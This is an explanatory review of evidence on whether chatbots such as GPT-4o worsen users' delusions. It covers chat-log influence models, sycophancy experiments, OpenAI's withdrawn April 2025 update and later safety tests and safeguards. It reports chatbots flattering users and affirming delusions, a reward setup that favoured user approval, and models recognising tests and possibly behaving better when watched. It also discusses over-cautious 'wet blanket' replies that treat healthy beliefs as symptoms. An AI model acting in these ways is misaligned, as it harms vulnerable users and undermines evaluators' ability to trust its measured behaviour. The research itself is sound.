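This does not rule out GPT-4o as a cause, because 28 cases are too few to reveal a moderate increase in the risk per user. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 cases, and a patient who used it in 2025 may have used a different model. The stronger evidence against GPT-4o is what it wrote in particular conversations.

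### Relapse after returning to a chatbot

When doctors suspect that a drug caused a rash, they stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. If the rash returns when the patient takes the drug again, they suspect the drug much more strongly. Ms. A's relapse after she went back to ChatGPT looks similar.

This reasoning works only if little else has changed and the illness does not tend to return on its own. Psychosis often returns, and Ms. A's medication and sleep had also changed. Pierre and colleagues also found that ChatGPT gave her little encouragement the second time. If its encouragement had been the main cause of her first episode, the second would be harder to explain.

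It is also hard to tell whether patients recover because they stop using the chatbot, since doctors usually change several things at once. Psychiatrists have little reason to publish a report on a patient who went back to nightly conversations with a chatbot and remained well.

Relapse would be stronger evidence that the chatbot causes the delusion if a patient's delusions returned each time heavy chatbot use resumed, while medication, sleep and drug use stayed the same. No doctor could ethically arrange this. But some patients will return to chatbots anyway, and a clinic that recorded their sleep, medication doses and chatbot use every week could see whether relapses followed heavy use.

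### Who influences whom in the chat logs

Mehta and colleagues have made the most serious attempt to measure a chatbot's influence on delusional users. They used the 19 donated logs, in which a language model had labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and compared two explanations. In one, the user and the chatbot each make the other's messages more delusional. In the other, the chatbot only echoes the user, and its replies don't affect what the user writes next.

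The model has four pathways. In belief reinforcement, delusional messages from the chatbot can make later delusional messages from the user more likely. In belief mirroring, the user's messages affect the chatbot's. In belief entrenchment, the user's earlier messages can affect their later ones, and in self-consistency maintenance, the chatbot's earlier messages can affect its later ones.

For each pathway, the model keeps a running total that increases with every delusional message and then decays. This total is a latent state, meaning that nobody observes it and the model infers it from the messages. For the chatbot's influence on the user, the equation is:

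new total = e^−λ × (old total + number of delusional chatbot messages since the user last wrote)

The larger λ is, the faster the influence fades. The model then predicts the user's next message:

log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + β₁ × total from the chatbot + β₂ × total from the user's own messages

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and each β measures the strength of one pathway. Baselines and pathway strengths vary from person to person. The totals reset to zero with each new conversation.

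To test the echo explanation, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. This took out three quantities: the pathway's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. They then compared how well the two versions fit the data:

2 × (log-likelihood with the pathway − log-likelihood without it) = 2,988.49, with 3 degrees of freedom

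If the chatbot's messages did not help predict the user's, this statistic would usually be around 3 and would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand times. The version with mutual influence therefore fits far better. However, with some 390,000 messages, even a small influence would produce a large statistic, so the test does not show how strong the chatbot's influence is.

The coefficients are a better guide to the size of the effect. For the chatbot's influence on the user, β averages 1.25 and the decay rate λ is 0.86. The half-life is ln 2 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.8 of a user message, so a single reply loses more than half its influence each time the user writes.

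A typical user has a 4.8% chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message when nothing delusional has come before it in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot then endorses one. Adding the full 1.25 to the log-odds would raise the chance to 15%, but this would be a mistake. In the formula in the paper's appendix, the influence decays once before it has any effect:

1.25 × e^−0.86 ≈ 0.53

−2.99 + 0.53 = −2.46, which is a probability of 7.9%

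In this model, the chance rises from 4.8% to 7.9%, then falls to 5.9% at the user's next message if the chatbot stops endorsing delusions. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the chance levels off at about 11%. The user's own delusional messages would raise it further because they have a separate effect.

The next table shows how strong each pathway was in the actual conversations, where influences from several messages could add up. The last column shows how many later messages a raised influence tended to last.

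| Pathway | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Messages with the odds raised at least 1.65 times | Persistence in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.46 times | 30.3% | 9 |
| User to own later messages | 1.48 times | 28.3% | 10 |
| User to chatbot | 1.27 times | 12.5% | 4 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.97 times | 47.1% | 17 |

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was clearly the strongest effect. In about a quarter of its messages, its earlier delusional statements raised the odds of another more than sevenfold. Users had sharp but brief effects on the chatbot, while its effects on users were gentler and lasted longer. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. Even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could keep repeating a false claim it had already made, although most public discussion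 blames sycophancy.

All of these influences are statistical. The method relies on Granger causality, which means that the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the other's own past values allow. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms because it helps to forecast them, but stopping the barometer from falling would not prevent a storm.

A user's worsening mania could lead both the user and the chatbot to write delusional messages. As the mania builds over an evening, the user might drop hints, and the chatbot, which writes longer messages, might spell out the delusion first. The user then states it plainly a few minutes later. The chatbot's message would predict the user's even if the user would have written the same thing anyway.

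The labels are another problem, because the language model judged each message in the context of the three before it. If the chatbot had just announced a cosmic mission, an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user may have looked more delusional than it was.

Mehta and colleagues did not measure what happened after the chatbot refused or corrected a user, so their results can't show whether a more sceptical reply would have helped. The results are still reasonable evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions, because the users' own earlier messages do not fully account for what they wrote after the chatbot endorsed their beliefs. They have little bearing on whether chatbots start psychosis, because all 19 people had come to harm and a model that resets with each conversation can't capture an illness developing over several weeks.

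### Experiments with healthy volunteers

Researchers can avoid these problems by running an experiment that randomly assigns each person a chatbot. They can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional, so they measure smaller changes, such as how certain people become about a political opinion.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts caused the change in certainty, while praise mostly made the conversations more enjoyable.

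Sycophantic replies have a similar effect in personal disputes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which more than 2,400 people in total either read about other people's conflicts or asked a chatbot for advice on their own problems. According to the summary of this research in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people who received sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to repair the relationship. A person whose family is questioning a strange belief might respond similarly, although nobody in these experiments had such a belief.

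The choice of comparison can make an effect look larger than it is. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with an ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 points with one instructed to confirm their guesses. It fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot chose examples that contradicted the guess, and by 56.8 points when people saw random examples. The ordinary chatbot added only a little confidence and mainly left people confident in guesses that better evidence would have made them doubt.

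Conlon and Schwardmann found the most reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Only some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

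A more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect but still did not make choices more extreme than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery, and accuracy improved on questions with a correct answer. They also note that in the political experiments, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes, which changed only when models were instructed to agree or disagree. Flattery can evidently influence people, but a typical chatbot may still do more good than harm on a typical question.

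Chatbots can also spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories, and people's belief in the theories increased. When the researchers also told the chatbot to be accurate, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and in those conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect, so accurate statements can also mislead. Being persuaded of a conspiracy theory is closer to a delusional spiral than a quarrel or a number puzzle is, but these chatbots were told to persuade, whereas users like Allan Brooks were asking ordinary questions.

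In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners who solved problems with a less sycophantic chatbot gave up more of their wrong beliefs than those who used a highly sycophantic one. Like the volunteers with disagreeable chatbots, they changed their minds when the replies changed. People with delusions often do not, so these results probably apply best to people who still have doubts, as Marta did in her second month.

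Most of the experiments also involve brief conversations, whereas Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours. The effects might accumulate over that time, or people might get used to the flattery and discount it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, covers five studies with 3,075 people in total, including one that lasted three weeks. In these studies, sycophantic chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships. This supports the idea that a chatbot could deepen isolation, but finding conversations with friends less satisfying for three weeks is far less severe than psychosis.

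Average effects are also a poor guide to rare harms. If one person in 1,000 reacted very badly to a sycophantic chatbot, a study of 1,500 people would include one or two of them, and the average would barely change. So the moderating effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Similarly, a small average rise in certainty does not mean everyone has moved slightly closer to a delusion.

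### Studies that could settle the question

National health registers could show whether first episodes of psychosis have become more common since 2022. If chatbots cause psychosis, the yearly number should rise and stay higher. If they only make it start earlier, the number should rise for a while and then return to its old level, and patients should be younger when they become ill. Neither change should appear if chatbots only supply the content of delusions.

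Registers could be used to rule out a large effect, but a small one would be easy to miss. If a region normally has 400 first episodes a year, chance alone would move that number between about 360 and 440 in most years. The Danish records contain 11 patients with worsened delusions in nearly three years, or about four a year, and an increase of that size would be indistinguishable from chance variation. A national register would make a small effect easier to detect, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of chatbots from other changes, such as trends in cannabis use.

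Researchers could also use the dated chat logs of people who became psychotic to compare the month before each person's first symptoms with earlier months. Family history and childhood experiences would be the same in both periods, so they could not explain a difference. Early illness still could, because it may increase chatbot use. To check for this, researchers could look at the person's searches, phone calls and social media posts over the same period. If these all increased along with chatbot use, the illness was probably driving the activity. If the chatbot began endorsing strange ideas while the person's other activity remained normal, the chatbot would look more like a cause.

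The UCSF study of patients' chat logs may soon provide some of the data needed. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that his group hopes to find markers of mania and psychosis in the logs. Such markers could help date the start of an illness more precisely than a family's memory can.

A better test of whether chatbots bring on psychosis would follow people at high risk before they become ill. Clinics could record their symptoms, sleep, drug use and chatbot conversations every month, then see who developed psychosis. The records would show whether heavier use came before or after worse symptoms. The people who stayed well would provide the comparison group that the donated logs lack.

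Such a study could include an experiment. Mehta and colleagues consider it highly unethical to recreate delusional spirals on purpose, but reducing a suspected risk is easier to defend. Researchers could give half the patients a less agreeable chatbot, or help them use chatbots less, and compare how many in each group develop psychosis. If 20% of patients would otherwise develop psychosis, detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 people in each group. Because the patient population is small, a trial that large would probably require several countries to cooperate.

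In August 2025 OpenAI moved most ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The change was close to an experiment because its timing had nothing to do with any individual's health. If GPT-4o was worsening delusions and GPT-5 does so less, new cases among ChatGPT users should have fallen relative to cases among users of other chatbots. OpenAI soon let paying users return to GPT-4o, which complicates the comparison because those most attached to the old model were probably the most likely to go back.

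A single hospital has too few cases to show whether a model change affects how many people become delusional. After GPT-4o's release, Vanderbilt recorded about 12 cases a year. Even if that fell to six the next year, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four. OpenAI has far more data, since it already estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. It could compare the weeks before and after a model change, provided that it judged only what users wrote. If it also judged the chatbot's replies, a more sceptical chatbot could lower the count even if users were just as ill.

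## Have newer chatbots stopped affirming delusions?

Newer versions of ChatGPT probably affirm delusions less often than GPT-4o did, but they have not stopped. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests. The main independent study tested ChatGPT in August 2025, about five weeks before OpenAI retrained it to respond better to delusional users, so it can't show whether the retraining worked.

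### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Users had complained that ChatGPT was flattering them and, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, "even supporting outright delusions". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

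The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. In training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did so.

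OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply at that moment. A man who has just been told that his theory will change physics may well press the button, but OpenAI can't learn from that how he is doing a month later.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence that the model behaved well, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if its numbers look good.

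Withdrawing the April update only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Allan Brooks began a three-week conversation about mathematics in May, after the rollback, and ChatGPT still told him he was making discoveries. The update was in general use for only a few days, so it can't be the main explanation for delusions that grew over weeks or months.

### Retraining GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, and on 3 October OpenAI updated it to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's answers. OpenAI also revised its published principles to state that the model should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may be related to distress. Its staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them to train the model and measure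 its progress.

The company reported three results for conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms.

| What OpenAI examined | Earlier model | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5, August version | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guides |
| 677 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Clinicians | 39% fewer undesired replies |
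| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | A language model | Acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% |

The rise from 27% to 92% is probably the least informative result, though it looks the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases its existing models handled badly. A different model with different weaknesses would probably have scored higher on it even without being safer overall. The grading also followed the guides OpenAI had used in training, so a high score shows that the model learned the company's idea of a good reply, but not whether such replies help people.

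The clinicians' comparison is more credible, and it found a much smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. OpenAI does not say how many undesired replies either model gave. If 50 of every 100 GPT-4o replies were undesired, about 30 of every 100 from the new model still would be. The clinicians also often disagreed about what a good reply is, reaching the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time across conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

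The 65% estimate matters most in principle, because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote to real users. It is also the hardest to check, because OpenAI first had to find the relevant conversations, which it describes as rare and difficult to detect.

Ms. A, the San Francisco patient, found GPT-5 harder to manipulate than GPT-4o, but she became delusional again anyway, largely without GPT-5's encouragement. Judging from this one case, reducing bad replies by a given percentage may reduce illness by a smaller percentage.

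### One message and three possible replies

OpenAI published an example of the reply it wants. In it, after a long conversation, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help. The table compares a shortened version of OpenAI's reply with two invented alternatives.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes | Effect on the belief |
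|---|---|---|
| Validating (invented) | The aircraft may be reacting because you noticed them. Keep a record of when they appear. | Treats the belief as true and gives the user a new reason to hold it |
| Neutral (invented) | That sounds terrifying. How long has it been going on? | Offers comfort without saying whether the belief is true |
| Grounding (OpenAI's) | You are clearly scared. Nothing in the sky can control your thoughts. Would you feel able to talk to a doctor or someone you trust? | Accepts the fear, disputes the belief and points to other people |

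Graders can easily agree about a reply that validates a delusion, but a neutral reply is harder to judge because a good therapist might well begin that way. Still, a user who has received a hundred neutral replies could take the lack of any objection as agreement.

OpenAI's reply is clearly better than either alternative, though a psychiatrist could still find fault with it. The belief that an outside force inserts one's thoughts is a classic symptom of schizophrenia. The full reply attributes the experience to stress and anxiety and suggests seeing a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you", which may make an urgent problem sound minor. It also includes "Let's keep talking" and ends with a question. That may be kind to someone who is alone and frightened, but if they have been up all night with a chatbot, it could keep them awake even longer.

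### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying subscribers who objected. Some told the company that they needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the old model's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for trying to please people. That tendency made GPT-4o risky for some users but was evidently part of its appeal to others.

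On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, presumably those who valued the model most. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Software developers kept access for longer.

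The retirement removed a model that appears in many of the known cases, but it could have been dangerous for a few of its remaining users. Some people who donated their chat logs believed that their chatbot was conscious and feared that the company would erase it. Alexander Taylor had believed that OpenAI killed the being he knew inside ChatGPT. Someone with such a belief might take two weeks' notice of a retirement to mean that the company was about to kill a conscious being.

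OpenAI also tried to give users some of what they missed. It says their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. In the same announcement, it promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", and it says a March 2026 update cut back on caveats. These are reasonable requests from most users, but granting them carries some risk. In research that Dohnány and colleagues cite, models trained to sound more empathetic were more likely to validate users' mistakes.

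### Where the "26 times" figure comes from

The main independent test is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. Using a standard interview for people at risk of psychosis as a basis, they wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, expressing suspicion, grandiose ideas, unusual perceptions or disorganised thinking. They also wrote 79 control messages of similar length and language without psychotic content.

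On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent every message to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o; and the free version available without an account. Blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). The clinicians could be kept from knowing which version wrote a reply, but hardly what kind of message it answered, because they had to read the message to judge the reply.

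The headline in PsyPost was that free ChatGPT is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately to psychotic delusions. The researchers used similar words in an early version of the paper, but the figure is a ratio of odds, 25.84, and not of probabilities. Suppose that 5% of the control messages received a reply that was less than fully appropriate:

odds for control messages = 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.053

odds for psychotic messages = 0.053 × 25.84 ≈ 1.36, which is a probability of about 58%

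A rise from 5% to 58% would make a bad reply 11 to 12 times as likely, not 26 times, though the increase would still be alarming.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives a different figure for the same free version, 43 times the odds. Both come from the same replies. Shen and colleagues obtained the 26 by analysing all three versions together and the 43 by analysing the free version separately. The separate analyses gave these results:

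| Version | Odds of a worse rating, psychotic compared with control messages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.1 times | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 times | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 times | 18.4 to 112.8 |

GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. The difference matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, according to JAMA Network, and so may be more likely to use the free version. But the intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-4o overlap too much to show whether replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 made ChatGPT safer.

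In an exploratory analysis, messages with grandiose or disorganised content were more likely to get a bad reply than messages that expressed delusions. Grandiose ideas may be harder to recognise as a symptom. A user who says they have found a new kind of mathematics may sound ambitious rather than ill, unlike one who says aircraft are stealing their thoughts. If the finding holds up, chatbots could be worst at responding to people like Brooks.

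The study also can't show how today's models respond, because OpenAI had released at least two new versions of ChatGPT by the time the paper appeared. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the results may understate the problem, because his team tested single messages and chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations.

### Longer tests with simulated users

Companies and researchers test chatbots in longer conversations by having one language model play the user while another replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* contains phased conversations designed for such tests. OpenAI now uses simulated users whose messages depend on what the chatbot has just written. Its older tests used a fixed dialogue and judged only the last reply, so they would have missed a chatbot that agreed with a delusion early on and later stopped.

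OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports six models' scores on a mental health test of this kind. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that do not break OpenAI's rules. All six scored between 97.7% and 99.6%, and the newest did slightly worse than some older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, scored 98.1%.

If about 2% of replies break the rules, a conversation with 50 chatbot replies would contain about one that does. The longest conversation in the donated logs had more than 5,000 messages. However, OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

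The average also doesn't show how the bad replies are distributed. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier statements were the strongest influence on what it wrote next. If one bad reply leads to more, a score of 98% could mean that most conversations contain no bad replies and a few contain dozens. Those few conversations would matter most, and OpenAI could make them visible by also reporting the share of conversations that went badly.

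Newer models are not always safer either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the equivalent test for self-harm, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried the new model with real users and said it would investigate why the results differed.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. OpenAI also tested it on conversations where the danger becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Delusional spirals often develop this way, but these conversations concerned self-harm and violence.

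An earlier project had the same limit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Similar summaries might help with delusions, since a theory that looks like idle speculation in one session may look different after 30 sessions on the same theme. OpenAI said it might try the method next in biology and cybersecurity.

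### Other companies' models

Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing focuses on the related problems of sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes mental health tests for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but no separate test for delusions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announces upgrades to both models, highlights gains in coding, reasoning and vision.

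A much broader audit could still catch some delusional conversations. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model plays users in many different situations and can rewind a conversation to try a different message. A judge model then scores Claude's behaviour on several dozen measures. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend heavily on the scenarios its staff wrote.

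Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. This is encouraging, but reducing sycophancy may not be enough. Augustin and colleagues argue that a chatbot can also strengthen a delusion by adding new material drawn from the user's life.

Google's Gemini eventually told Brooks that his discoveries were impossible, but Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that it convinced his son he was on a secret mission. The best-known case involving xAI's Grok is Adam Hourican's. Individual cases cannot show how often either chatbot affirms delusions, or whether newer versions do so less. Shen and colleagues tested only ChatGPT.

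Developments Today's *Researchers tested whether leading chatbots escalate or defuse apparent psychosis* reports that models from different developers varied considerably. If one chatbot responds more cautiously than another to the same messages, then language models don't inevitably affirm delusions, and developers can reduce the problem.

### What simulated users and single messages miss

Conversations in which a model plays a deluded user can show what a chatbot writes, but not how its replies affect a person. The model follows its instructions and does not go without sleep, withdraw from family or return the next morning with a firmer belief. A blunt correction might score well in such a test but lead a real user to switch to a chatbot that agrees. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased.

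Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal workings largely distinguished tests from real use. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but even a modest effect could matter for a score of 98%, because a small rise in failures outside the test would be large relative to the remaining 2%.

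Judging replies one at a time can also miss harmful conversations, because they can contain plenty of good advice. ChatGPT sent both the London patient and Ms. A some sensible replies, and a grader who saw only those replies would have passed them.

The graders also need checking. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues note that existing tests lack clinical validation and are hard to run at scale. They study whether language models can judge replies to people with psychosis. The chat log study shows why validation matters, since the human majority upheld some kinds of label nearly every time and others less than half the time.

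### When caution goes too far

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unusual but healthy idea as a symptom. For example, a widow might write that her husband came to her in a dream and told her to forgive their son. In her church this is an ordinary thing to say, so her belief is not a delusion. A reply that disputes the visit and offers her a crisis line would insult her and wouldn't help. Similarly, a novelist who wants help with a plot about aircraft that steal thoughts doesn't need grounding exercises.

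Needless corrections could easily outnumber justified ones. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT wrongly challenged only one in 1,000 of the other messages, it would make about ten needless corrections for every message that might call for one.

The companies have noticed signs of over-correction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. So a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once, at least for requests in general. This may be harder with delusions, because the same statement can be a symptom in one person and a religious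 belief in another.

The rest of the conversation often helps to distinguish a delusion from an ordinary religious belief. If a man writes that God has spoken to him, the belief alone is little evidence about his health. His message is more worrying if he adds that he has not slept for three nights and is giving away his savings. A chatbot could urge him to sleep, to wait before giving away any more money and to talk to someone who knows him, without giving an opinion on whether God spoke.

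Shen and colleagues used neutral control messages, so they could not test whether ChatGPT mistakes religious or creative ideas for illness. Their method could measure both this error and the affirmation of delusions if researchers put the same unusual statement into two conversations, one with signs of illness and one without. Clinicians would then mark down a chatbot that affirms the statement in the first conversation or treats it as a symptom in the second. Clergy or novelists might be better judges of some of the healthy versions.

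## Do break prompts, detection and referral to humans work?

Besides retraining their models, companies have added safeguards such as prompts to take a break and alerts to a relative. No published trial appears to show that any of these prevents or shortens a delusion. The evidence comes from simulated conversations, experiments on healthy people and the companies' own descriptions. The safeguards that bring in another person respond mostly to talk of suicide or self-harm, which someone calmly convinced of a cosmic mission may never mention.

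| Safeguard | What sets it off | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Break prompt | A long session | A suggestion to pause, which the user can dismiss |
| Session limit | A fixed amount of use | No more replies for a while |
| Reminder | The start of a chat, or a set interval | A notice that the chatbot is not human |
| Classifier | Signs of risk in the messages | Usually nothing, unless another safeguard follows |
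| Routing | A classifier's flag | Replies from a different model |
| Fresh conversation | Usually the user's own choice | An empty chat, though saved memories may carry over |
| Ending the conversation | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | A closed chat |
| Crisis referral | Talk of suicide or self-harm | A helpline number |
| Trusted contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger | A warning that the company may notify the contact |
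| Human review | A classifier's flag | Often nothing |

### Break prompts and session limits

Break prompts have a sensible aim, since most patients in the detailed case reports had lost sleep. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend break prompts and "sleep nudges" for people who use a chatbot very intensively, but report no trial of either. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, but gives no figures on how many people then stop.

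Online gambling offers some indirect evidence. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages across 1.6 million slot-machine sessions. Of the gamblers who received a simple message, 0.67% stopped playing, compared with 1.39% of those whose message also invited them to think about their own gambling. The wording evidently made a difference, but nearly all the gamblers in both groups kept playing.

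A chatbot user in a manic episode may be even harder to persuade to take a break, because people in mania don't feel that they need sleep. A fixed limit on use would be harder to ignore than a prompt, but the user could switch to another chatbot. The limit might also leave someone who depends on the chatbot for company too distressed to sleep.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a different kind of on-screen message, warnings about the risks of AI. Paid volunteers installed a browser extension and saw the warnings in ChatGPT or Claude for about a week. The study did not establish that the warnings changed the volunteers' behavior, partly because the volunteers may have used chatbots for different tasks from one week to the next.

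A company could test break prompts much more thoroughly at little cost. It could randomly assign users to see a prompt after one hour or three, then measure when people log off and whether they return the same night.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Few users seem to forget that they are talking to an AI, which is when reminders would help most. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which 98% of participants who saw no label still knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw a label.

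People attached to a companion chatbot usually also know that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Telling a lonely person that their only source of support is not a person could make them feel lonelier. In the most extreme cases, they warn, it could encourage a wish to leave this reality and join the chatbot. One young person expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The researchers are raising concerns rather than reporting measured effects, and they ask for studies of when reminders help.

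Many delusions also don't conflict with the reminder that the chatbot is a machine. Users who think they have awakened a conscious machine already agree that it is a machine, and some may take a repeated notice from the company as an attempt to silence it. The reminder would contradict the software developer who believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies, though a fixed delusion could survive that.

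A notice about how chatbots behave might be more useful. In the same persuasion experiment, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, simulated users who were warned were far less likely to spiral. A notice could therefore tell users that the chatbot tends to agree with them, and that its agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

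### Scanning conversations for signs of psychosis

A classifier is a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories, such as "possible psychosis" and "no concern". Its main problem is again the low base rate. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is OpenAI's weekly estimate, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else:

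7 × 0.90 = 6.3 affected users flagged

9,993 × 0.01 ≈ 99.9 unaffected users flagged

6.3 ÷ (6.3 + 99.9) ≈ 0.06

Only about 6% of the flagged users would be true cases. With 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week and still miss 56,000 of those affected. Catching all seven affected users would raise the 6% only to about 6.5%. Reducing false alarms would help much more:

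| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 users | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 39% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 86% |

How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what the company does with a flag. If a flag only makes the chatbot a little more careful about endorsing strange claims, 94 false alarms in every 100 flags may do little harm. The same rate would be unacceptable if each flag led to a phone call to the user's family.

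Actual classifiers make many mistakes. The one that Mehta and colleagues used on the 19 donated chat logs found 80% of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, and 67% of its flags were correct. The logs came from people who had been through a delusional spiral, so a much smaller share of its flags would be correct among ordinary users. Mehta and colleagues say their method is not suitable for diagnosing people, screening a population or automatically restricting accounts.

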